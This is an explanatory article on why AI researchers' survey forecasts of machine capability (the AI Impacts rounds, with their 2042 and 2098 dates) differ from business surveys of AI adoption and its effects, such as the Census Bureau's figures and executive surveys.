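# Researcher forecasts of AI capability and practitioner reports of AI adoption: how far apart they are and why

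## What AI could do and what gets used: two questions, two kinds of survey

Much of the evidence on how artificial intelligence (AI) will change work comes from surveys of two groups. Since 2016, the research group AI Impacts has asked people who publish AI research when machines will be able to do what humans do. Economists and statistical offices ask businesses whether they use AI and what it has changed.

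The findings of the two kinds of survey seem at first to conflict. In the latest AI Impacts survey, conducted in December 2024 and published in September 2026, researchers gave a 50% chance that by 2042 machines will do every task better and more cheaply than people, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report on the results. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, the United Kingdom, Germany and Australia. It found that 69% of the firms actively use AI, and that nine in ten executives report no effect on employment or productivity at their own firm over the past three years.

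The researchers gave a date for something that does not exist yet, while the executives described the previous three years. Neither figure therefore shows that executives are behind the times or that researchers are out of touch. Even once a machine can do a job, several conditions must be met before a firm runs differently because of it, and any of them can delay the change for years.

### From a working system to a changed workplace

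The task must first be feasible, meaning that a well-resourced developer could build a system that does it, whether or not anyone would use the result. The AI Impacts surveys use a similar definition. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, which covers the 2022 and 2023 rounds, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues told respondents to call a task feasible if "one of the best resourced labs could implement it in less than a year", and to ignore whether any lab would choose to, so a task can count as feasible without a product or a customer.

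Automating the task must then be cheaper for the employer than going on as before. The deployment cost is everything a user pays to put AI to work: customising the system, connecting it to existing software, running it, checking its output and maintaining it. Much of this cost can be the same for a small office as for a large company, so a system may pay for itself at the company but never at the office. Even within one trade, automation therefore won't become cheaper for every employer at the same time.

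A public authority also has to approve some products, such as driverless lorries and diagnostic software, before anyone may operate or sell them. By contrast, a firm can usually start drafting letters with a chatbot the day it decides to.

The firm must next install the system and rearrange work around it. Here it runs into organisational barriers, which are obstacles inside the firm, such as data in the wrong form, staff without the skills, or a senior colleague who still has to review everything and now has more to review. Finally, an effect has to show in output or jobs. It may not, even where the system works well, because the task was a small part of the job or because staff spend the saved hours on something else.

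These steps don't always happen in this order. Developers apply for approval before they know the price, and many firms buy software without first establishing that it pays. But a technology does have to be possible to build before any firm can use it.

Adoption is the use of AI by a firm or a worker. It ranges from occasional use to full reliance, so an adoption figure means little unless its author says how much use counts as adoption. For example, more than two thirds of the executives Yotzov and colleagues surveyed use AI regularly, but their average use is 1.5 hours a week. Diffusion is the spread of adoption across an economy over time. A system that one hospital adopts in a given year may take decades to spread among hospitals.

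The researchers' surveys deal almost entirely with the start of this chain. Their headline question concerns high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), the point at which "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers", and it includes the instruction "Think feasibility, not adoption." The words "more cheaply" bring in part of the cost condition, but the wording leaves open whether respondents should count only the cost of running a machine or also the cost of fitting it to a particular firm. A respondent who included the second cost would presumably give a later date. The questions about single tasks, such as folding laundry or building a payment website, include no cost comparison.

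Business surveys start with adoption instead of capability. Yotzov and colleagues asked executives about their firms' use of AI, its effects so far and the effects they expect over the next three years. Those questions cover the last condition well but the one before it only partly, because a firm that says "we use AI" may have rebuilt a production line or bought one employee a chatbot subscription. The two kinds of survey largely miss permission and deployment cost, so evidence on them has to come from regulators, cost studies and the history of particular occupations.

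Even specialists mix up the stages. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the research organisation RAND, draws much the same line between technical capability, operational deployment and the transformation of society. Yet it wrongly describes another AI Impacts question, on the full automation of labour (FAOL), as requiring "economic deployment" as well as capability. FAOL is the point at which every occupation could be fully automated, and the question came with the same instruction to consider feasibility and ignore adoption. (The review discloses that language models drafted most of its text, with people checking it.) A reader who accepted the review's description would mistake the researchers' much later date for FAOL, 2098 in the latest round, for a forecast of when firms will have replaced their workers,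 which the survey question did not ask for.

### A worked example

Every number in this example is invented. Pharmacists at a chain of 500 pharmacies check each prescription for dangerous drug combinations. In January 2028 it becomes feasible to build software that does the check as well as they do. The regulator approves a product in January 2031. The chain then equips 100 branches a year and finishes in January 2036.

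Suppose that in 2026 a researcher predicts that AI will become able to check prescriptions in 2028, and the operations manager of a pharmacy chain predicts that AI will be doing the checking in all his pharmacies in 2036. Both turn out to be right, because once AI is able to do the work, approval takes three years and installation takes another five.

In July 2033, halfway through the installation, the manager could truthfully give three surveyors very different impressions. The firm uses AI, so a count of firms would include it as an adopter. AI checks about half of its prescriptions. AI has had no effect on employment. If checking takes a tenth of a pharmacist's hours and the software saves half of that, it frees 5% of pharmacists' hours at an equipped branch and 2.5% across the chain, and the pharmacists spend that time talking to customers.

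If the researcher had said 2040 and the manager 2036, the two forecasts would contradict each other. Most forecasts are given as probabilities, and for any given year, the chance that the chain has installed the software cannot exceed the chance that the software is feasible. A researcher who gives feasibility by 2036 a 30% chance therefore disagrees with a manager who gives full installation by 2036 a 60% chance, and slow adoption cannot explain the difference.

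The same pair of dates can also arise when the manager and the researcher disagree about the technology. Suppose a second manager thinks that no software could do the check before 2034 and that approval and installation would then take only two years. He also answers 2036, though his date for feasible software is six years later than the researcher's. A conditional forecast, which is a forecast of one thing on the assumption that another has happened, would show the difference between the two managers. If asked how long full installation will take once the software is feasible, the first would say eight years and the second would say two.

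The probability also falls with each added condition. Suppose someone gives each of the first four conditions (feasible, cheaper, permitted, installed) an 80% chance of holding by 2036, provided that the ones before it hold. The chance that all four hold is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 41%. This person thinks each step is likely, but also that the pharmacies probably will not have made the change by then. A 50% date, the year by which a forecast gives an event an even chance of having happened, can therefore be much later for a changed workplace than for the capability behind it.

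So the executives' reports of no effect are weak evidence against a feasibility date of 2042, or even a much earlier one. But by the same reasoning, a forecaster whose date passes without visible results can always blame slow adoption. This explanation is credible only where someone can point to a working system and to what is delaying its adoption. Sarma and colleagues judge that differences of definition account for much of the apparent disagreement about AI timelines but leave a substantial part unexplained, since people with similar training, in the same organisations and with the same data, still reach very different conclusions.

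### Who answers, and how to read the answers

In the AI Impacts surveys, a researcher is someone who has recently published. For the latest round, the organisers wrote to 19,874 addresses of people with a 2023 paper at one of six leading venues (five conferences and a journal). This list is the sampling frame, and the results hold at best for the people on it. Portfolio reports the organisers' view that the sample probably includes too few staff of the leading AI companies, because those companies publish less and less at such venues. This may make the forecast dates later. Some leaders of those companies expect AI at roughly human level within one to four years, according to Sarma and colleagues, though a chief executive's view is a poor guide to what the company's engineers think.

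A practitioner here is someone who decides on, pays for or works with AI in an ordinary firm or profession, not someone who develops it. Finance directors and radiologists both qualify, but they see different things. In Yotzov and colleagues' data, executives expect AI to reduce employment at their firms slightly over the next three years, while employees expect it to rise slightly. Results from business surveys also depend on whether the surveyor counts firms or workers. If one firm with 910 employees uses AI and nine firms with ten employees each do not, only 10% of the firms use AI, but 91% of the workers have an employer that does.

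The researchers' survey had a response rate of 15% in the 2023 round and 10% in the latest, where 2,052 people replied and the organisers kept 1,580 after removing those they had invited by mistake. Low rates are normal for large expert surveys, and they distort the results only if the people who stay away think differently from those who take part. Grace and colleagues tried to limit this by paying respondents and revealing little about the content beforehand, and they found no sign of a large distortion when they checked. They also report that only 7.6% of respondents had thought extensively about the timing of smarter-than-human AI. This is evidence against the suspicion that enthusiasts and alarmists filled the sample, but it also means that most of the forecasts came from people who had not given the subject much thought.

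Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, is one known case of selection. He says in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* that he read the questions and declined the invitation because too many of them took what he called an "AI-doomer" perspective. How many others did the same is unknown. The survey's leader complains in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that misunderstandings about the method have led people to underrate it. Business surveys are also subject to selection, because managers with nothing to report about AI have little reason to respond.

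The median is the middle answer when all the answers are put in order. If nine firms in ten report no effect, the median effect is zero, even if the tenth firm has gained so much that the mean is well above zero. The researchers' 50% date is calculated differently, although commentators often call it a median. Each respondent gives three pairs of a year and a probability. The analysts fit a smooth curve to each person's three points, average the curves, and find the year in which the average reaches 50%. The average may not match any respondent's own forecast. The single year also doesn't show how spread out the averaged forecast is. AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* recommends quoting two points instead, and for the automation of all tasks or occupations it gives a 20% chance of feasibility by 2048 and an 80% chance by 2103.

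A framing effect is a change in answers caused only by the wording of a question. Grace and colleagues tested for one by asking about the same belief in two ways. They asked half of the respondents how many years it would take for the chance of HLMI to reach 10%, 50% and 90%, and the other half how likely HLMI was within certain numbers of years, usually 10, 20 and 50. In 2023, answers to the first version put a 50% chance of HLMI 17 years away, and answers to the second put it 34 years away. The published date combines the two. A gap that large is a good reason to distrust any argument that depends on a five-year difference between surveys.

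Both groups also have something at stake. Researchers gain funding and standing if AI looks momentous. A manager who has just bought an expensive system wants it to succeed, while a professional whose fees depend on a task has a motive to doubt that software can do it. These interests push answers in different directions even within a group, so nobody can correct for them by shifting all the answers one way.

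It is easier to judge what each group is in a position to know. Grace and colleagues concede that their respondents, though experts in AI research, may lack forecasting skill or knowledge of the non-technical factors that affect AI's course. Managers know their own budgets and staff but have no special knowledge of what AI researchers will achieve next year. A researcher's view of how fast hospitals will buy software is closer to a well-informed guess than to expert testimony, and so is a hospital manager's view of what the software will be able to do in 2035.

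## AI researchers' forecasts: the AI Impacts surveys

Katja Grace has led the AI Impacts survey four times, in 2016, 2022, 2023 and December 2024, and has kept almost all the questions the same. Readers can therefore compare the forecast dates across rounds, with some allowance for changes in who was invited.

The 2016 survey went to researchers with a recent paper at NeurIPS or ICML, two major machine-learning conferences. The 2022 survey went to only a random half of the authors at those conferences, because AI Impacts shared the address list with another survey team. For 2023 the organisers added three conferences (ICLR, AAAI and IJCAI) and a journal (JMLR), and tried to reach every author. Grace and colleagues report that they collected about 21,800 names and found addresses for 20,066, of which 18,459 worked. In a small pilot, people offered $50 replied at a substantially higher rate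 than people offered nothing, so the organisers offered everyone $50 for the questionnaire, which took about 16 minutes. The December 2024 round drew on the same six venues.

| Round | Replies (response rate) | 50% date, HLMI | 50% date, FAOL | Years between |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 (21%) | 2061 | 2136 | 75 |
| 2022 | 738 (17%) | 2060 | 2164 | 104 |
| 2023 | 2,778 (15%) | 2047 | 2116 | 69 |
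| December 2024 | 2,052 (10%), of which 1,580 analysed | 2042 | 2098 | 56 |

The figures for the latest round come from Portfolio's news report. The number of replies in 2016 comes from that round's paper, *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2018), and the other figures come from Grace and colleagues. Portfolio gives the 2022 HLMI forecast as 2059 instead of 2060. The forecast was for 37 years from the summer of 2022, so the difference is probably rounding.

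In 2016 researchers put HLMI 45 years away, and in 2024 they put it 18 years away. Eight years of that 27-year drop are elapsed time, and the other 19 come from researchers moving the forecast date earlier. Most of this shift came in the fourteen months before October 2023, when the HLMI date moved 13 years earlier and the FAOL date moved 48 years earlier. Between 2016 and 2022, the HLMI date had moved by only one year, and the FAOL date had moved 28 years later. ChatGPT and two widely signed letters warning about the dangers of AI came out during those fourteen months. The wider invitation list does not explain the jump, since 58% of the 2023 respondents had published at the original two conferences and their opinions were very close to those of the full sample.

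Forecasts for individual tasks moved much less. Of the 32 tasks that appeared in both 2022 and 2023, researchers moved 21 earlier and 11 later, and the average change was one year. Compared with 2016, they had moved 15 of 18 tasks later, even though the forecast for HLMI, which includes all of those tasks, had moved 14 years earlier. This is partly arithmetic, since a task expected in 2028 cannot move 13 years earlier, and a task that the 2016 respondents expected by 2022 has to move later if it still hasn't been achieved. Still, the big revision of 2023 seems to have come more from a general impression of progress than from a reassessment of particular abilities.

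Differences in who replied seem to have had little effect on the forecast HLMI date. The organisers compared 369 people who answered in 2023 with 589 who did not. Researchers in industry were 61% as common among the respondents, and people with at least 1,000 citations were 69% as likely to reply as the average invitee. But neither citation count nor years in the field had a significant effect on the HLMI forecast. People in Asia were 84% as likely to reply as the average, and respondents who took their first degree there expected HLMI 11 years sooner than the others. On a rough calculation, correcting for the lower response rate in Asia would bring the date forward by about a year.

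The age of the answers may matter more. The latest respondents answered in December 2024, before the AI models of 2025 and 2026 existed, so the 2042 date doesn't show how those models have changed their views.

### What the wording counts and what it leaves out

AI Impacts asked about 39 single tasks, about HLMI and about FAOL. Almost every phrase in the definitions rules something out.

| Words in the question | Where they apply | What they exclude |
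|---|---|---|
| "one of the best resourced labs could implement it" | Single tasks | The abilities of ordinary software companies |
| "in less than a year if they chose to" | Single tasks | Whether anyone has built the system yet, or wants to |
| "unaided machines" | HLMI, FAOL | Systems that need a person to check or finish the work |
| "every task"; "all occupations" | HLMI; FAOL | Partial automation, however extensive |
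| "better and more cheaply than human workers" | HLMI, FAOL | Machines that only equal people, or beat them at a higher price |
| "Ignore aspects [...] for which being a human is intrinsically advantageous" | HLMI, FAOL | Roles that need a person as such, for example a juror |
| "Think feasibility, not adoption" | HLMI, FAOL | Permission, purchase, installation and the time a system takes to spread |

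The word "unaided" in the definition of HLMI excludes most of what firms report as AI use. A bank whose clerks answer twice as many letters with a chatbot's help is a heavy adopter, but its clerks are still aiding the machine, so the bank's experience does not count towards HLMI. In principle, AI could transform office work without changing the HLMI date.

The words "more cheaply" rule out a robot surgeon that outperforms every human surgeon at ten times the price. But the question leaves open whether the cost of fitting a machine to a particular firm counts, and it doesn't specify a wage or country. A machine that does bookkeeping for $12 an hour, all costs included, would be cheaper than a bookkeeper in Zurich but more expensive than one in Dhaka, and respondents had to decide for themselves which of the two was the "human worker".

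The descriptions of single tasks specify only a level of performance, such as folding laundry "as well and as fast as the median human clothing store employee", and leave out price. This is one reason the forecast dates for these tasks are so much earlier. In 2023 researchers gave all but six of the 39 tasks at least an even chance of being feasible within ten years.

FAOL has almost the same wording as HLMI, with occupations in place of tasks. If anything, it is slightly easier to meet, because it requires only that suitable machines "could be built" for any occupation, whereas HLMI requires that machines "can accomplish" every task. Respondents to the HLMI question, but not the FAOL question, also had to assume that "human scientific activity continues without major negative disruption". The HLMI date is therefore a conditional forecast, and someone who fears a great war or a worldwide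 ban on AI research would actually expect HLMI later than the date they gave.

### From three answers to one date

The analysts fit a gamma distribution, which statisticians often use for waiting times, to each respondent's three year-probability pairs. Its cumulative curve starts at zero today, rises, and levels off towards 100%. The curve has only two parameters, one for its shape and one for how far it stretches along the time axis, so it usually passes close to the three points instead of exactly through them. The group's 50% date is the year in which the average of all the curves reaches 50%.

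In a hypothetical example, three respondents each estimate how many years it will take for the chance of HLMI to reach 10%, 50% and 90%.

| Respondent | 10% | 50% | 90% | Chance within 31 years, from the fitted curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 3 years | 10 years | 23 years | 96% |
| Ben | 10 years | 30 years | 70 years | 51% |
| Chloe | 65 years | 200 years | 465 years | 3% |

A gamma curve with a shape of 2 fits all three sets of answers well. The chance of HLMI within *t* years is then 1 − (1 + *t*/*s*)e^(−*t*/*s*), where the scale *s* is 6 years for Ana, 18 for Ben and 120 for Chloe. The three curves average 50% at 31 years, so that is the group's 50% date, although Chloe sees almost no chance of HLMI by then.

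The number of sceptics strongly affects the group's date, but how extreme they are hardly matters. If Chloe said 2,000 years instead of 200, and her other answers were stretched to match, the simple average of the three middle answers would rise from 80 years to 680. The average curve would still reach 50% after about 32 years, because Chloe's answers add almost nothing to it by then. But if a fourth person joined who agreed with Chloe's original answers, the group's date would move from 31 years to about 58.

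This is also why the analysts' handling of "never" answers doesn't matter much. In 2022 they replaced "never" with the longest time any other respondent gave, and in 2023 with 100 million years. Grace and colleagues report that the exact value of this upper limit made no difference to the 2023 results.

Some respondents struggled with the format. In 2023, 206 of about 2,750 people gave at least one set of probabilities that fell over time, which is impossible because an event that has happened by one year has also happened by every later year. The analysts removed those answers. In the published graphs, the band around the 2023 curve is narrower than the band for 2022 because more people took part, which makes the estimate of the average more precise. The narrower band does not show that individual forecasts converged, and the organisers do not claim that they did.

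The framing effect in the 2023 round matters more than any of this. Respondents who were given fixed probabilities put HLMI 17 years away, while those given fixed years put it 34 years away. Fixed years produced later dates in each of the first three rounds. The fixed years for HLMI were 10, 20 and 40, rather than the 10, 20 and 50 used for other questions, because the organisers kept a slip from an earlier survey for consistency. Perhaps people who see a list that runs to 40 years take 40 years to be a normal wait, but Grace and colleagues offer no explanation. The framing effect does not undo the change since 2022, because even the later 2023 figure of 34 years is below the 37 years that the two formats combined gave in 2022.

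In 2024, Tom Adamczewski reanalysed the 2023 answers for AI Impacts, examining the implicit choices in how the curves were fitted and averaged. He combined the answers about tasks with those about occupations and got a 50% date of 2073, between the original analysis's 2047 for tasks and 2116 for occupations. Combining them is sensible if the two questions are about the same event, much as the organisers already combine answers for fixed years with answers for fixed probabilities, but if respondents had two different events in mind, 2073 is not a forecast for either.

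### Every task by 2042, every occupation by 2098

A machine that can do every task can do all the tasks in any occupation, such as nursing or plumbing. FAOL should therefore arrive with HLMI or very soon after, and could even come first, since some tasks belong to no occupation. Yet in every round, researchers have forecast FAOL more than half a century later than HLMI. The organisers assigned these questions at random, so differences between respondents are unlikely to explain the gap.

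Grace and colleagues say they do not know the cause. They think it may be a pure framing effect, or that respondents see less of a connection between tasks and occupations than logic suggests. They also point to the assumption of undisturbed science, which only the HLMI question contained, and to what came before the FAOL question. According to Portfolio, the researchers who ran the latest round still find the size of the gap unclear and suggest that definitions and phrasing explain part of it.

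The assumption about science probably explains only a little. Suppose a respondent sees a one-in-five chance of a disruption that would permanently prevent full automation. Their overall probability of full automation then reaches 50% when their probability assuming no disruption reaches 62.5%. That makes their date later, but the delay would reach 50 years only if they were much more pessimistic about disruption or their probability rose very slowly over time.

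The preceding questions are a more plausible explanation. Before giving a date for FAOL, respondents estimated when four occupations would be fully automated (truck driver, surgeon, retail salesperson and AI researcher). They then had to think of an occupation that would be among the last to be automated and estimate a date for it. So when they reached the question about all occupations, they had already thought of a job that is hard to automate and given it a late date. The survey did not ask the HLMI group to think of the hardest task.

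There is some evidence that the HLMI group did not think of the hardest tasks unprompted. The 2023 respondents expected AI to write a bestselling novel around the early 2030s and to prove theorems worthy of a top mathematics journal about 20 years later, around 2050. That is about as late as they expected HLMI, which ought to come later than any single task because it includes every difficult thing that people do. Respondents probably took "every task" to mean something like general competence and took "all occupations" more literally.

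Respondents may also have considered adoption, despite being told not to. The word "task" brings to mind a test that a machine passes or fails, while "occupation" brings to mind employers, licences, unions and patients who prefer a human doctor. A researcher asked when surgery will be fully automatable may well imagine a hospital without surgeons and give a date for that. Grace and colleagues do not include this possibility among their explanations.

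It is unlikely to be the main one, though. The same respondents gave retail salespeople and truck drivers an even chance of being fully automatable within roughly fifteen years, so mentioning an occupation did not by itself add decades. The gap also grew from 75 years to 104 between 2016 and 2022 and then shrank to 69 in little more than a year. Researchers can't have changed their views on how slowly employers adopt machines by that much in that time. Such swings are more typical of a date far out on a flat curve, where a slightly larger share of sceptics is enough to move it by decades, as in the example with Chloe.

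Two comparisons give some support to the earlier date. The 2023 survey also asked researchers how far their own area had come towards human-level performance since they began working in it. If progress continued at the same average rate, the median area would reach that level in 19 years. That is close to the 24 years of the direct HLMI forecast and far from the 93 years for FAOL, although human-level performance in one area is an easier target than superiority in all of them. Other forecasters who rely on judgement were also nearer to the HLMI date. Grace and colleagues list forecasts from the website Metaculus (2039 as of 2023, and 2031 by 2025) and the forecasting group Samotsvety (2043). These forecasts concern somewhat different events, and the forecasters read much of the same news as the survey respondents.

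Anyone who compares researchers with firms should therefore quote both dates, because executives can look complacent next to 2042 and well informed next to 2098, even though both years come from the same survey and the same kind of respondent. In AI Impacts' answers to critics, Grace describes the forecasts as rough estimates and sees little reason to think them highly reliable. She defends collecting them by arguing that policy depends on guesses about the future anyway.

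### Older surveys and other definitions

The term high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) is older than the AI Impacts series and used to mean something easier. *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2025), a survey from 2012 and 2013 that first appeared in 2016, used it for a machine able to "carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human". The AI Impacts definition is much more demanding, since it requires machines to beat every worker at everything for less money. Sarma and colleagues attach the older wording to the AI Impacts survey when they discuss the 69-year gap between HLMI and FAOL in 2023. This makes the gap look reasonable, because most professions would be automated long before the last one, but the gap is still puzzling under the wording that respondents saw.

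Baobao Zhang and colleagues ran a similar survey in 2019, but they reworded or altered many of the questions, according to AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022). Its forecast dates therefore do not belong in the same table as those from the AI Impacts surveys.

In *The Future of Employment*, which first circulated in 2013, Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne estimated that 47% of American employment was at high risk of automation. This was the best-known estimate from those years, though it did not come from a survey of forecasts. Frey and Osborne considered only technical capability and said they were not trying to estimate how many jobs employers would actually automate. Many later readers took the 47% for a forecast of job losses, which also assumes that adoption follows capability. In 2017 Toby Walsh asked AI and robotics experts and members of the public which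 occupations were at risk. The experts were more cautious than the public, as he reported in *Expert and Non-expert Opinion About Technological Unemployment* (2018).

In 2018, Ross Gruetzemacher and colleagues asked people working in AI for a share of tasks instead of a date, and published the answers in *Forecasting extreme labor displacement* (2020). The respondents thought it was already feasible to automate 21.5% of human tasks, and expected that share to reach 40% in five years and 60% in ten. An economist can compare the 2018 share with what firms were using that year, which isn't possible with a forecast of a distant date. Unless employers had already automated more than a fifth of all tasks, feasibility was ahead of adoption by this estimate four years before ChatGPT.

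## What firms report: the Census Bureau and executive surveys

The fullest official record of how many firms use AI is the US Census Bureau's Business Trends and Outlook Survey. The survey has asked about AI since September 2023 and represents all US businesses with employees except farms, according to the bureau's *Business Trends and Outlook Survey Data Release* (2026). Every two weeks, the bureau sends the questionnaire to 200,000 of the 1.2 million businesses in its sample, so each business receives it every twelve weeks, as the software developer Simon Willison (2026) explains in *The U.S. Census Bureau and "Super Intelligence"*.

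At first the Census Bureau asked businesses whether they had used AI in the previous two weeks "in producing goods or services". The share answering yes rose from 3.7% in September 2023 to about 10% by late 2025, according to the economist Alex Tabarrok's *AI and Employment* (2026). The bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) contrasts this kind of use with simple tasks such as drafting emails. That distinction is clear for a bakery but not for a law firm, whose product consists largely of documents, so two law firms that used AI in the same way may well have given different answers.

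On 17 November 2025 the bureau began asking about use "in any of its business functions" instead, and the share answering yes jumped to 17%. Because the new wording caused that jump, comparing 3.7% in 2023 with 25% today would greatly exaggerate the growth. Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks* lists all the bureau's figures since the change. Kent Applied is a consultancy that sells AI services to healthcare organisations.

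| Question | Two weeks ending | Businesses answering yes |
|---|---|---|
| AI "in producing goods or services" | September 2023 | 3.7% |
| | Late 2025 | About 10% |
| AI "in any of its business functions" | 16 November 2025 | 17.3% |
| | 3 May 2026 | 19.5% |
| | 4 October 2026 | 24.6% |
| The same, with AI renamed "Super Intelligence" | 18 October 2026 | 24.2% |
| | 1 November 2026 | 25.0% |

With the question wording unchanged, AI use rose by 7.3 percentage points in 46 weeks. Single readings are less reliable than the trend, partly because consecutive readings come from different businesses. For example, the share fell from 18.9% to 17.5% between late January and early February 2026, but was rising again two weeks later.

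The bureau last changed its wording after President Trump issued an executive order telling federal agencies to call AI "Super Intelligence". The survey now uses that name, with a note giving the old one. In the first results after the change, 13.9% of businesses said they did not know whether they used it, up from 9.6%, and slightly fewer answered yes, according to IBTimes UK's *More US Businesses Say They 'Do Not Know' Whether They Use AI*. Nobody has established that the new name caused the increase, and the bureau changed its examples of AI use at the same time. Among businesses that answered yes or no, the share saying yes rose from 27% to 28%.

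An earlier dip attracted more attention. Under the old question, use among businesses with at least 250 employees peaked at about 14% in the summer of 2025 and then fell to about 12%. Mint's *Investors expect AI use to soar. That's not happening* took this as a sign of weak demand and cited other surveys with similar results. In one of them, the share of Americans using generative AI at work fell from 46% in June 2025 to 37% in September. But under the broader Census question, use among these large businesses rose from about 30% in February 2026 to about 41% in October, by Willison's calculation. The two questions measure different things, so large firms may still have cut back on AI in production for a few months, but they did not give up on AI in general.

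### Why other surveys find more users

In the winter of 2025–26, between 17% and 19% of businesses told the Census Bureau that they used AI. In the same months, 78% of the American executives surveyed by Yotzov and colleagues said their firms used it, according to the National Bureau of Economic Research's summary *Global Evidence on Business Use of AI* (2026). The 69% quoted earlier is the average for four countries, and Business Standard's *AI's productivity promise remains elusive for 90% executives, study finds* gives the other three figures as 71% for the United Kingdom, 65% for Germany and 59% for Australia. Such disagreement is normal in this field, and Yotzov and colleagues note that recent estimates of AI adoption differ by more than a factor of ten.

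Several other counts lie between these two. Bonney, Breaux and colleagues (2026), in *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, weight the Census answers by each business's number of employees. Allen (2026), in *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy*, quotes a survey that puts the question to individuals. Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence, Productivity, and the Workforce*, asked nearly 750 senior financial executives whether their firms had invested in AI. The St. Louis Fed's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026) presents data from Ramp, which sells payment cards and expense software to businesses and can see what they spend on AI. PYMNTS's *New Data Shows Small Businesses Use AI to Grow Without Hiring* reports a commercial survey of small businesses.

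| Who is counted | What counts as adoption | Share | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| US businesses with employees | Use in any business function in the last two weeks | 18% | Winter 2025–26 |
| The same, weighted by employment | The same | 32% | Winter 2025–26 |
| US workers | Using generative AI for work | 41% | November 2025 |
| Ramp's business customers | Paying for an AI product or service | Over 50% | September 2026 |
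| Firms of US financial executives | Having invested in AI in 2025 | 59% | Winter 2025–26 |
| Small businesses | Using AI at least occasionally | 74% | 2026 |
| Firms of US senior executives | Currently using at least one AI technology | 78% | Winter 2025–26 |

Firm size accounts for some of the spread. Large firms use AI more than small ones, and most firms are small, so the Census share rises from 18% to 32% when large employers are given more weight. But even a sample of only businesses with 250 or more employees would have given about 30% in early 2026, far below 78%. Firm size also doesn't explain the PYMNTS figure for small businesses. In October 2026 the Census share was between 21% and 24% in every size class below 50 employees, less than a third of what PYMNTS found.

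Adoption estimates also depend on which firms are sampled. Ramp's measure is in one respect the strictest in the table, because it excludes free chatbots and AI features inside other software, yet it gives about twice the Census share. Firms that manage their spending through a financial-technology company are probably also quicker than most to buy other new software. The data describe Ramp's customers and don't give a national total, although the St. Louis Fed describes them as showing that "more than half of all businesses" pay for AI.

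The adoption rate also depends on how much use counts as adoption. In the PYMNTS survey, 88% of small businesses had tried AI, 74% used it at least occasionally and 44% used it frequently, and a headline could give any of the three as the adoption rate. PYMNTS is a trade publisher for the payments industry. Many of its readers sell technology to small businesses and would welcome signs of demand, which is a reason to treat its choice of headline figure with some care.

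Examples in a survey question can have a similar effect. Until October 2026, the Census Bureau illustrated AI with "machine learning, natural language processing, virtual agents, voice recognition". A shopkeeper who writes advertisements with ChatGPT might not recognise this as natural language processing. Yotzov and colleagues count a firm as a user if it uses any one of several technologies. A shopkeeper would recognise the most common of these, text generation with large language models, which 41% of firms use according to NBER. If the executives saw the technologies as a list, as seems likely, the list would have reminded some of them of uses they had forgotten.

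Finally, the person who fills in the form may not know whether the business uses AI. Nearly a tenth of businesses answered "do not know" to the Census question even before the change of name. Mint reports the argument that employees may answer more positively about their own use than managers do about the business. Defenders of the Census figures reply that only the government can reach a truly representative sample of firms.

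They have a good case for using the Census share to measure how common AI is among American businesses, most of which are small and few of which are in software or finance. Even for that purpose, the share is probably somewhat too low, given the old examples and the "do not know" answers. It is a much worse guide to how many people work with AI.

### Effects so far, and effects expected

The surveys give different figures for how many firms use AI but fairly similar ones for its effects. More than 90% of the executives surveyed by Yotzov and colleagues report no effect on employment at their firm over the past three years, and 89% report none on labour productivity, defined as sales per employee. These figures come from the revised paper of March 2026. The abstract of another version gives a looser figure of "more than 80 percent" for both.

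The average effect on productivity was a gain of 0.29% over the three years, or about 0.1% a year. If the 11% of firms that noticed an effect account for all of it, they gained an average of about 2.6%, which would be a respectable result for a single firm.

Such small effects are to be expected given how little time people spend using AI. The executives use it for an average of 1.5 hours a week, and the same team surveyed about 3,000 American employees, who use it for 1.8 hours. If AI doubles an employee's speed during those 1.8 hours, the employee does an extra 1.8 hours' worth of work in a 40-hour week, a gain of 4.5%. Doubling is a very large improvement in speed, and the calculation also assumes that the employee spends no time correcting mistakes and uses every hour saved. The gain from a smaller improvement would be hard to distinguish from normal variation between years.

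The same executives expect larger effects over the next three years. On average, they predict that AI will raise productivity by 1.4%, raise output by 0.8% and cut employment by 0.7%. These figures are roughly consistent, since output growth is about equal to productivity growth minus the fall in employment. Only 75% of executives expect their firm to use AI during those years, against 69% now, so most of the expected gains must come from firms that already use AI getting more out of it.

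According to NBER, firms expect an average employment cut of 0.7%, but roughly 60% expect no effect, about 15% expect a cut of less than 5%, and about 5% expect a larger one. The economists calculate that the average cut amounts to about 1.75 million fewer jobs across the four countries by 2028. About two thirds of that reduction would come from hiring fewer people. American executives expect the biggest changes, with productivity up 2.3% and employment down 1.2%, while German and Australian executives expect productivity to rise by about 0.9%.

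Employees disagree with executives about AI's effect on jobs. The employees surveyed, all American, expect AI to raise employment at their firms by 0.5% over three years, and they expect a productivity gain of 0.9%. The paper's abstract compares their employment forecast with the executives' four-country average of −0.7%, a gap of 1.2 percentage points. The fairer comparison is with American executives, who forecast −1.2%, a gap of 1.7 points.

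Neither the executives' forecast nor the employees' can be checked yet. The executives probably know more about hiring because they set the budgets, but they may know less about how much of a given person's work AI can do. Employees see that more directly, although they have an obvious reason to hope that AI can't do their work.

Baslandze and colleagues conducted their survey in the same winter. Of their 748 responses, 603 came from the regular panel of the CFO Survey, which Duke University runs with the Federal Reserve Banks of Richmond and Atlanta, and the rest from business associations and Duke alumni. The median firm had 118 employees, many more than a typical American business. On average, these executives credited AI with raising productivity by 1.8% in 2025 alone, several times the increase that Yotzov and colleagues found over three years.

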